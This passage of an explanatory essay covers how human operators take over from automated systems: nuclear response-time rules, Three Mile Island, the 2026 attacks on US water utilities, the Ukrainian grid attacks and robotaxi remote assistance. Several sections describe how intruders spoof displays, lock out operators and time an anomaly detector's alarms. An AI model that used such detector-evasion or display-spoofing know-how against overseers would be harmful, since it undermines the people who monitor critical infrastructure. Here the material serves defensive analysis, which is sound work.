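The standard matches the 30-minute rule for a rare event that needs five manipulations, is stricter when more are needed, and is much more lenient for common events. Lee and colleagues compare the figures for a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries some of the coolant out of the reactor's main circuit. Korean safety analyses assume that nobody responds for 30 minutes. The NRC allowed credit for operator action after 10 minutes in the American design on which the Korean plants are based, and the standard would permit it after 7 or 14, depending on how the analyst classifies the break. A longer assumed delay makes the calculated consequences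 worse, so the researchers, who work for a Korean nuclear engineering company, consider 30 minutes too conservative here.

According to Lee and colleagues, the standard's numbers come from simulator measurements and cover 95 per cent of responses. But *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), by the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, records that in 1995 the committee advised against using the standard to settle the issue because its technical basis was not available for review. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for identifying, calculating and validating the times for a plant's manual actions.

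### How regulators test a manual action

A plant owner can sometimes save money by replacing an automatic function with an instruction to the operators. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that a growing number of American plants had made such changes without properly considering human performance. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new water source when an alarm showed that the storage tank supplying them was low. The switch took more than ten manual actions, and after a procedure change the analysis allowed 11.3 minutes for it.

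The owner had tested crews on a simulator, but the simulator could not reproduce the hardest case, in which an important valve fails to close automatically. The analysis also left out mistakes that operators might make and have to correct. The NRC concluded that the evidence did not support the shorter time.

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) describes a fuller test for actions that operators carry out around the plant during a fire, which distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that succeeds in one attempt out of three is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under varying conditions.

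The test compares the time available to act with the time needed. Engineers calculate the time available from the physics of the plant and the fire, normally assuming that the fire damages the equipment at the worst moment. They measure the time needed by having a randomly chosen crew carry out the action, from the first alarm to the final check. The crew should wear breathing apparatus if a real fire might require it, and nobody should lay out the tools beforehand. If smoke could seriously reduce visibility, the analysis should generally not rely on the action.

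A drill still leaves out many possible causes of delay, such as a jammed valve, a locked door, water on the floor or a slower crew than the one tested. The time available therefore has to exceed the measured time by a margin. The NRC staff had some reason to distrust estimates made without a drill. In one extreme case, a complex task estimated to take 30 minutes took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration.

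### A worked example: pulling fuses during a fire

To find out how large the margin should be, the NRC asked six experts to consider several hypothetical fires. In the first, heat may damage electrical cables and open the reactor's relief valves, letting coolant escape. An operator can prevent this by going to an electrical cabinet and pulling the right fuses.

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
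| Detect and locate the fire, find the procedure | 5 | 5 |
| Choose and instruct an operator | 1 | 6 |
| Walk to the cabinet | 1 | 7 |
| Identify and pull the fuses | 1 | 8 |
| Report back to the control room | 1 | 9 |

The exercise assumed that the action would be too late if it came more than 20 minutes after the first indication of the fire. The drill time is 9 minutes, so the margin is 11 minutes.

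The experts first estimated that a real fire might add 1 to 30 minutes to the 9-minute drill time. After discussing their reasons, they revised this to 9 to 18 extra minutes, with most of their totals close to double the drill time. Doubling it gives 18 minutes, which is less than the 20 available, so the action counted as reliable. However, two of the six experts had revised totals over the limit, at 21 and 27 minutes.

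A late alarm reduces the margin quickly. If the fire develops as before but the first indication comes d minutes late, 20 − d minutes remain.

- At the pace of the drill, the operator succeeds if 9 ≤ 20 − d, so the alarm can be up to 11 minutes late.
- With the drill time doubled, the condition is 18 ≤ 20 − d, so the alarm can be only 2 minutes late.

An alarm that comes three minutes late therefore makes the action unreliable by this measure, even though a drill timed from the alarm would still take 9 minutes. Under the British approach, this action would not normally receive credit. The analysis would require at least 34 minutes, with 30 for diagnosis and 4 for the rest.

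The experts' estimates varied with the task. In their second example, the valves have already opened and the operator pulls the fuses to close them. Four of the six experts estimated that this could take nearly three times as long as in the drill. For a 24-minute job that two operators had to coordinate from different rooms, the six experts' estimates of the total time ranged from 28 to 46 minutes and averaged about one and a half times the drill time. The NRC had planned to write a margin into its regulations but abandoned the plan, and NUREG-1852 presents the factor of two only as an illustration.

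### Turning the conditions into a probability of failure

A time margin leads to a yes or a no. Engineers who calculate a plant's overall risk need to know how often operators would fail, and the methods for estimating this are called human reliability analysis. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues published for the NRC in 2005. It starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action, and multiplies each by factors for the conditions. These are some of the factors for a reactor at power:

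| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | × 10 | × 10 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Extreme stress | × 5 | × 5 |
| Little training or experience | × 10 | × 3 |
| Poor procedure | × 5 | × 5 |
| No procedure | × 50 | × 50 |
| Poor displays | × 10 | × 10 |
| Missing or misleading displays | × 50 | × 50 |

Good conditions lower the estimate. Thorough training, for instance, halves it.

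Take an operator who is under high stress and has barely enough time for a diagnosis. The failure probability is 0.01 × 2 × 10, or 20 per cent. If the displays are also misleading, multiplying by 50 gives 1,000 per cent, which is impossible. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which p is the starting probability and M the product of the factors:

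P = pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

With p = 0.01 and M = 1,000, the result is 91 per cent. The need for a correction shows how rough the method is. Its factors rely heavily on older methods and expert judgement, and multiplying them treats the conditions as independent, although lack of time itself causes stress.

A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, separately estimates the probability that the crew runs out of time. The NRC has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study ways of calculating that probability. For example, suppose that half of all crews would pull the fuses within 9 minutes and that about two thirds would take between 6 and 13.4 minutes (the spread is invented). If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow crews, about 2 per cent of crews would need more than the 20 minutes available. If the alarm came five minutes late, about 10 per cent would run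 out of time.

The International HRA Empirical Study, the largest comparison of such predictions with the performance of real crews, tested 14 crews of licensed operators in simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without seeing the results. One of the accidents was a leaking tube in a steam generator. In the standard version, 1 of the 14 crews missed the deadline for isolating the leak. In a harder version, a broken steam pipe and missing radiation readings hid the leak, and 7 of the 14 crews missed the deadline even though they had five more minutes.

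The analysts were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be difficult, but their probabilities for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and they tended to be too optimistic about the hardest tasks. A later American study found large differences even between teams that used the same method. Neither study can show whether an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right, because that would take thousands of trials.

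The hardest task in the Halden study involved a relief valve that had stayed partly open while its indicator showed it closed. Seven crews had five minutes to order a second valve behind it closed, and all seven failed. This fault was worth testing because a stuck relief valve with a misleading indicator had caused the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power.

### Three Mile Island: fast action on a wrong diagnosis

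At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open and coolant poured out.

The control panel light for this valve went out, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

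About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. The operators had no instrument that directly measured how much water covered the core, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that normally contains a cushion of steam. That level was rising. Their training had emphasised never letting the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They concluded that the system held too much water, and less than five minutes into the accident they switched off one emergency pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

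The system was losing water, and as the pressure fell, some of the remaining water boiled and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. Other instruments showed that the pressure was falling while the level rose, and that the pipe behind the relief valve was hot. Both were signs of a leak, but the operators attributed the heat to a small leak they already knew about. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing the backup valve behind it. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted.

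The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling running. They intervened quickly and followed their training. Extra time by itself would not have helped, because they kept the same wrong explanation for two hours, and the person who finally acted on the evidence against it had not been part of the original diagnosis.

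In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, but the lesson did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

ONR's principle that operators should not be able to disable a working safety system directly addresses this kind of mistake, but it can also make it harder to stop a system that a false signal has started. American plants also changed their emergency procedures so that operators no longer have to identify the accident before they respond. The new procedures start from symptoms, such as falling pressure or insufficient cooling, and give steps for restoring the function that is failing.

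### Reactors that can wait for days, and AI in the control room

Newer designs extend the half hour to days with passive safety systems, which cool the reactor through gravity, natural circulation and evaporation instead of powered pumps. Westinghouse designed the AP1000, which is in service in China and the United States, to stay safe for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action or an external power supply. After that, people have to replenish the cooling water. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, places its reactor modules in a large pool. According to the company's analysis, the modules would keep cooling indefinitely without operators, electricity or added water. The NRC approved the current version of this design in May 2025, but no plant of this kind has operated yet.

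These periods come mainly from analysis and from tests on scaled-down equipment, and they assume that the passive system is switched on. A long waiting period helps operators only if they can tell whether the cooling is running. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, Unit 1 had an older type of passive cooling system. The operators had stopped it, as their procedures required, to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and minutes later the tsunami cut the power to its valves and indicators. The station's managers believed for hours that it was still working.

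AI has so far played a smaller role in nuclear plants. Under US rules, only licensed operators may work a reactor's controls, and one must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. In 2025, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California introduced a generative AI system to help staff search the plant's many technical documents. Such a tool could help operators find a procedure faster, but it might also lead a hurried operator to the wrong one.

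In 2024 the British, Canadian and American regulators jointly published principles for AI in nuclear plants, under which the scrutiny a system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. An AI system that helps operators diagnose an accident would have to pass much the same tests as a manual action, with real crews, timed drills and faults that make the system's advice wrong.

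## Water and power utilities under attack: taking over by hand

The valve light that misled the operators at Three Mile Island was a design flaw in the control panel. An intruder in a plant's control computers can cause the same confusion deliberately. In July 2026, attackers interfered with water utilities across the United States, and staff in several towns had to work pumps and check tanks in person. The controllers were conventional automatic ones that ran fixed programs and used no AI. The attacks are still useful evidence about handovers because staff took over at short notice from controllers they could no longer monitor or trust.

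### How an intrusion differs from a failure

An intruder can find out who is on duty and which gauges they rely on, and plan the attack around both, whereas equipment fails for reasons unrelated to either.

Attackers can target the operators' displays. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and was discovered in 2010. According to the engineer Ralph Langner's 2013 analysis, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves, raising the pressure in the centrifuges. The alarm software received the same recording as the operators' screens, so neither gave any warning.

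Duplicate sensors protect less well against attacks than against faults. Suppose each of two gauges has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading wrongly. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong together one time in a million. But if both gauges report over the same network, an intruder who controls that network can falsify both readings about as easily as one.

An intruder can also control whether and when an anomaly detector raises an alarm. Take the cumulative-sum detector from Furrer's aircraft example, with a noise allowance k of 2 and an alarm threshold h of 20. A fault that shifts the reading by 6 sets off the alarm after about five messages. An intruder who knows the settings can avoid the alarm, random noise aside, by holding the shift at 2, or set it off at once, at any hour they choose, by shifting the reading by 25.

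An attacker can use a false alarm to draw a small staff to the wrong site, persuade operators to switch off automatic controls that were working, or wear out their attention. In RTE's grid competition, three faked alarms would have used up a full attention budget and kept the agent from raising another for the next 16 hours.

Finally, an intruder can lock the operators out, which is what happened to the water utilities.

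### New passwords and new addresses

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as a pump or a valve. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs a stored program and sets its outputs. The program might start a well pump when the water in a tower drops below one level and stop it when the water reaches a higher one. Staff supervise the controllers from a screen that may be miles away. Many utilities had connected their controllers to the internet through cellular modems, which saved staff a drive to each site.

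On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the attacks in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached two models of Rockwell Automation controller, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, over the open internet. They changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords. At least one organisation also found altered programs at several of its sites.

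After an attacker changes a controller's address and password, the controller may keep running its program, but the operators' screen still requests data from the old address and receives nothing. The operators cannot tell whether the pump is running or how full the tank is, a condition called loss of view. The new password also stops them from connecting to the controller to correct the address. Equipment can stop too, for instance if the controller at a well waits for a level reading from the controller at the tower.

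The FBI received reports of flooding and of lost pressure, which can let untreated ground water seep into the pipes. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that officials in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice after a pump station failed in the middle of the night.

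CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted in July across at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The agency judged that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall attacks affecting operations at so many targets at once. Both statements can be true because a utility can lose its automatic controls and still deliver water. Minnesota, where attackers hit more than 30 systems, counted a system as affected once investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not the water supply was interrupted, according to Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026).

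According to the FBI and EPA, the effect on each utility depended on the controller's model, the function it supported, whether it only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and the utility's ability to switch to manual operation. The agencies give no figures showing how much manual operation contributed. A utility that lost only a remote reading might have come through well without any skill in manual operation.

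US officials suspected Iran of the July wave but had not formally attributed it by late August, according to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026). They had attributed an earlier campaign, which used more dangerous methods, to a group affiliated with Iran. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and other agencies, 2026) reports that this group falsified data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that a process could become unsafe without warning. At one site the group's replacement program kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

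In this respect, a blank screen is a lesser problem than one that shows normal readings, because operators can see that something is wrong and have a reason to send someone to look.

### Braham: 90 minutes of repairs and two days of water

Braham is a town of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis. On the morning of Monday 27 July, a plant operator noticed that the water tower needed refilling but the well was not pumping. The mayor, Nate George, told MPR News that the plant had power but "no controls".

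An employee noticed by chance that a pump was not running when it should have been. No one had received a takeover request. At about 9:30 a.m. the city announced that its treatment plant was offline "for an unknown reason", and it did not identify a cyberattack until a few hours later, according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). The staff had begun to act well before the city published that diagnosis.

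Workers in Braham cut off the affected system, reloaded it from a backup and got the plant running again within 90 minutes, according to ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), which cites CBS News. McLaughlin writes that workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump, and that it took a couple of hours. Both accounts could be true if the crew ran the pump by hand while reloading the controller. The difference matters for anyone who wants to copy Braham's success, because running the pump by hand requires a hand switch, while reloading the controller requires a backup.

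In the meantime people drank what was in the tower, which usually holds enough for two days. The time available in such a case is roughly

time available = (water stored − reserve) / rate of use

The reserve is the water that has to stay in the tower to maintain pressure and fight fires. If we ignore the reserve, a full tower can supply the city for 48 hours, and a 90-minute repair takes about 3 per cent of that time. Braham's tower was not full, since it was already due for refilling. If it had been a quarter full, it would have held 12 hours of water. The city also asked residents to use less water for a few hours. If they had halved their use, the water would have lasted 24 hours instead of 12.

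Most of this time can disappear before anyone notices the problem. In Plymouth, a larger city hit in the same attack, equipment went offline at about 12:30 a.m. If Braham's well stopped then too, up to nine hours passed before Braham's announcement. A tower that was a quarter full would have left three hours, enough for a 90-minute repair but not a four-hour one. A simple low-water alarm independent of the main controller could have saved most of the lost time.

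Such a modest response was enough because the city had water in storage. The operators did not have to understand the attack or act within minutes, and they had time to correct mistakes. But a water tower protects only the supply. It would not have helped if the attackers had changed the treatment and nobody had noticed until the water reached the tower. The city reported no such change.

A week later the plant was still disconnected from the internet and staff were running it manually. George told the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center that nobody could change anything at the plant without being inside it (*Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026). A remote attacker therefore has nothing to connect to, but if something goes wrong at night, one of the public works department's two employees has to drive in.

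### Plymouth: sixteen sites without readings

Plymouth has about 80,000 residents. At 12:30 a.m. on the same Monday, 14 of its lift stations went offline and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings, according to *One Week Later* (2026) by the local broadcaster CCX Media. A lift station pumps sewage high enough to flow on by gravity. If the pumps stay off, the sewers fill up and wastewater can back up into basements.

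The city disconnected its equipment from outside networks and switched to full manual operation. Crews drove to the lift stations and towers to check that they worked, and the city put extra staff on duty. "We plan for these types of events," public works director Michael Thompson said in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). The City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reports that crews restored the connections on Tuesday afternoon and that water levels and quality had not suffered. The crews had worked without remote readings for about a day and a half.

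Here the number of sites made the takeover hard. Suppose, for illustration, that each visit takes 20 minutes including the drive, and that a blocked lift station overflows after two hours. Real times vary with the rain and the time of day. One crew would need more than five hours to visit all 16 sites, which is too slow, but four crews could do it in 80 minutes. The crews also have to keep returning, because a pump that was running during one visit may stop within the hour, so the limit is how often they can get back to each site.

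Two other Minnesota cities reported switching smoothly to manual operation. The City of Maple Plain (2026) credited contingency procedures with keeping its water and wastewater services running, and South St. Paul gave a similar account. Both accounts come from press statements the cities wrote to reassure residents on the day. Towns that fared badly had less reason to publicise it, and the state kept the names of most affected systems confidential. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026) reports that no Minnesota city issued a boil-water notice. Utilities in other states did, so manual operation did not succeed everywhere.

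### Ukraine: closing the breakers by hand

When an intruder opens a power company's circuit breaker, the customers supplied through that breaker lose electricity at once, and the operators can only shorten the outage.

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, an operator at a power distribution company in western Ukraine saw his cursor start to move by itself, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's 2016 reconstruction for *Wired*. The cursor went to the controls for a substation's breakers, opened one and confirmed the command. The operator grabbed his mouse, but it had no effect. The computer then logged him out, and he could not log back in because the attackers had changed his password. He watched them open one breaker after another.

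Attackers struck three distribution companies within half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Over months of preparation, they had got into the office networks through infected email attachments, stolen passwords and used the companies' own remote access to reach the control systems. They also planned for the operators' response. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so that the control rooms could not close the breakers again remotely. They wiped computers and arranged for the backup power in two of the control centres to fail. At one company they flooded the call centre with calls, which blocked customers' outage reports, a source of information that no one can falsify from a control computer.

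Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring electricity everywhere within one to six hours. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and more than two months later workers still had to operate the breakers manually at the substations with damaged equipment. The manual takeover worked because the breakers could be operated on site and the companies had people who knew how to do it. Experts told Zetter that many American power companies would have had a harder time because their systems lack a manual backup.

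A second attack a year later may have tried to exploit this strength. In December 2016, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off power to part of the city for about an hour. It also wiped the operators' control software and tried to disable the protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers intended the outage as a first step. In his account, the operators would hurry to restore power by hand, without a view of the grid and without knowing that the protection was off, and the resulting surge could destroy equipment. The attempt to disable the relays failed because of a programming error.

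Slowik inferred this plan from the malware's code, and nobody has confirmed it. If he is right, the attackers provoked a handover because they needed the operators to act, and operators who followed their emergency procedure perfectly could still have caused the damage. A crew therefore needs to check that the protection still works before reconnecting anything by hand, even though the check leaves people without electricity for longer in winter.

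### Should recovery be automatic?

All of these takeovers took an hour or more. In *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, a response to a US government consultation that opened in 2024, Alvaro Cardenas argues that this is too slow for many systems. Human analysts can take hours or days to investigate an attack and restore a system. A chemical reactor with rising pressure may explode before an analyst understands the problem, and a self-driving car under attack may run someone over before a remote operator can step in. He concludes that such systems need algorithms that keep them safe during the attack.

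Some processes are too fast for a person to take over. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) describes an extreme case. A four-legged robot corrects its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, which no person could do, and a delay of 50 milliseconds on its communication link can make it miss a step on a staircase. An attacker can also jam or alter the link to the operator, leaving the robot with nobody to hand control to.

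Existing recovery methods, including Cardenas's own, steer an attacked system to a safe state that its designers chose beforehand. He acknowledges that recovery fails if nobody has loaded such a state or if the chosen place is not safe at that moment. He proposes two layers. The lower one follows the simplex architecture, in which a simple, thoroughly checked controller takes over from a complex one before the system leaves the region from which it can recover. Above it, an AI model would choose the goal. In his example, a drone comes under attack over a city, and the model looks at the camera images, compares possible landing places and their risks, and picks a roof.

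This would deal with a missing or outdated list of safe states, but it gives the attacker a new target. If the drone lands whenever it detects an attack, an attacker can ground it by launching an attack it will detect. If it uses its camera to choose a roof to land on, an attacker who can falsify the image might influence the choice. Cardenas calls for recovery that is secure as well as efficient, but does not discuss an attacker who triggers recovery on purpose. Sabouri rates defences for a robot's perception as largely experimental, whereas those for its communications are already in use in the field.

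Many computer systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops an intruder from guessing the password, but it also lets the intruder lock out the real user by entering wrong ones. In a plant, that user might be the only operator on duty.

A 2017 incident at a Saudi petrochemical plant supports both sides. Intruders put malware into the controllers of the safety system, which shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. The malware apparently caused an error, and the controllers shut down part of the plant. As Cardenas wants, the automatic response put the process into a safe state before anyone understood the attack. But it also showed that someone who can disturb the safety controllers can stop the plant.

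Designers usually judge an automatic response by how often it will act unnecessarily. If a faulty sensor would trigger a shutdown once a year and each shutdown stops production for an hour, the expected loss is one hour a year. But an intruder who can falsify the sensor's readings could trigger the shutdown every night, raising the loss to 365 hours a year. The average rate of false triggers is therefore a poor guide to the damage an attacker could do. A better test is whether the plant could tolerate the response repeatedly and at the worst possible moment. Stopping a pump when its tank is full passes this test easily, landing a drone on the nearest roof may fail it, and cutting off a hospital's electricity certainly fails it.

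This suggests dividing the work between automatic systems and people according to how quickly the process can cause harm. Where harm comes within seconds or a few minutes, an automatic response is necessary, and designers should keep it simple, hard to reach from the network and tolerable if an intruder triggers it. Where a tank or a tower provides hours, a person can go and look first, and an automatic system that makes large changes based on doubtful data adds risk for little gain. Braham's water supply clearly belonged to the slower kind. Even so, a project described by McLaughlin and funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA aims to train AI agents to defend water systems against intruders in real time. Such agents could reduce the hours that an attack goes unnoticed. Letting them operate the pumps as well is a separate decision, and the case for it is much weaker in a town with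 two days of water.

### What a manual takeover needs when someone is attacking

Operators need at least one measurement that does not pass through the computers under attack, such as a pressure gauge on the pipe or a level mark on the tank that someone can read on site. A second screen is not enough if it takes its data from the same controller. These instruments are most useful if staff also compare them with the screen during normal operation. Otherwise, when the two disagree, staff will not know whether an intruder has altered the reading on the screen or the gauge was already faulty.

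The equipment also needs controls that work without the controller. Many pumps have a switch with hand, off and automatic positions, and in the hand position the motor runs regardless of what the program commands. But on some installations the switch is only an input to the controller, so it fails when the controller does. A pump in the hand position may also lose its automatic stop and keep running until the tank overflows. A float switch wired directly to the motor prevents this, and it serves the same purpose as the relays that the attackers near Kyiv tried to disable. Rockwell's controllers also have a key switch whose run position blocks changes to the program. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to use it, but only after checking the program, because the switch would otherwise lock in any changes an intruder has made.

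Staffing limits how long manual operation can last. Keeping one person at a plant around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people at 40 hours each. Braham manages with two because they can fill the water tower during the day and go home. Its storage makes up for missing staff as well as slow repairs. A town with two employees and a small tower can't rely on storage for either.

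The FBI and EPA tell utilities to practise operating by hand and to test their backups and standby systems routinely. Water utilities already had reason to do so before 2026, because EPA and CISA (2024) had described attacks on operators' screens that forced utilities back to manual operation. According to international guidance on AI in industrial control, staff may also lose their manual skills. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. This would suit a small waterworks, because a well pump is easy to run by hand and the water stored in the tower gives operators time to correct mistakes.

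Nuclear regulators' experience with timed drills suggests how to make the practice realistic. Timing should start when the pump stops, not when somebody announces the exercise, because noticing the failure may well take longer than everything else. The network should be off, including any telephone system that depends on it. The less experienced employee should sometimes do the drill at night while the other one is on holiday.

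Returning to automatic control is the last part of the takeover. To restore a controller that the intruder has locked, the utility needs a clean copy of its program, and in many towns only the contractor who installed the system has one. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), from the water sector's information-sharing body, advises utilities to keep their own copy in a secure place. Utilities also have to check that the copy is clean and that the controller is no longer open to the internet, or they may hand control back to the intruder. In Plymouth, the automatic system was running again a week after the attack, but crews were still making manual checks.

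This equipment is not advanced, but small towns struggle to pay for it. ASIS reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has called for federal money for manual controls, physical safety devices and regular exercises. Some utilities have chosen to keep older methods. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote technology out of his system because he could not afford to keep it secure. For the others, volunteers and researchers opened a help centre in August 2026. The country has more than 150,000 water systems, and more than 100 had contacted the centre by late November, according to Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*.

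## Robotaxis that ask a remote operator for help

When sixteen of Plymouth's sites went offline together, the city needed enough people to visit them all. Robotaxi companies can face the same staffing problem on a larger scale, because a few dozen people in distant offices answer questions from thousands of driverless cars. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many cars to request help at about the same time, and some blocked the road while they waited. A few weeks later in Austin, Texas, a remote operator gave the wrong answer to a car's question about a school bus.

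### Advice instead of control

A robotaxi carries passengers but no driver, so nobody on board can take over. When it encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can ask for help with a single decision while still controlling the steering and brakes. In this process, called remote assistance, the car slows or stops if necessary, sends camera images and a question to a remote worker, and uses the answer to decide what to do. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link.

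In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) compares the companies' replies. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, explained that its software assigns each question from a car to an available worker trained for that type of request. Some questions need only a yes or no. For others, the worker draws a path around an obstacle, and the car checks the path against its own sensors before following it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

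According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves its question before the answer arrives. The data link accounts for only a small part of this time. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American offices, and 250 milliseconds for its offices in the Philippines. Another company, Motional, reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the worker and 80 back. Such a link would add 380 milliseconds to a remote driver's reaction time, and a car at 30 mph travels about five metres in that time. The delay matters much less when a worker is advising a stopped car, although the scene may have changed by the time the advice arrives.

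Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. This lets them move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it. Tesla refused to disclose how often its staff intervene, which Markey's office considers especially concerning because the staff can drive the cars themselves. In its letter to Markey, Tesla also did not answer his question about crashes in which remote staff played a part.

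Waymo has a much narrower tool for a car that has stopped in a fast lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move off the road at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Who answers the questions

In February 2026, Waymo had more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, or roughly one worker for every 43 cars. The company declines to publish a ratio. The true number of cars per worker varies because some cars are parked or charging and not every worker can answer every type of question.

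About half of the workers are in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences and learn American road rules in training. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a worker in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

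Waymo's workers practise on recordings of real events and must pass a test for each type of request before they answer live ones. They repeat their certification every six months, and a mistake suspends it until they retrain. This training suits the job better than general driving experience would, because workers have to judge an unfamiliar scene within seconds and then move on to another car in another city. They therefore start each request without the awareness that a driver builds up along the way.

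Interiano says Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if the remote worker never answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. This requirement is a useful test for any such arrangement. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection, but in San Francisco the connection worked and the remote workers were busy.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but in some cases a car also requested confirmation from a remote worker and waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its service was new, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

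The arrangement worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo's Chinmay Jain later told city supervisors that the outage had lasted into the evening and that the cars were cautious at fully dark junctions, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun had set a few minutes before five, which may have made the junctions harder to judge, but Waymo did not name darkness as a cause. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

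Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests for help. The closest figures are that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, and that the 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer between noon and 11 p.m. Neither figure shows how many requests there were. The count of long stops leaves out cars that got an answer within a minute, and some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this treats each stop as a separate car.

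More than 96 per cent of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and move the car.

The stops also delayed other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another before more fire engines could get through. The city's records probably miss some incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

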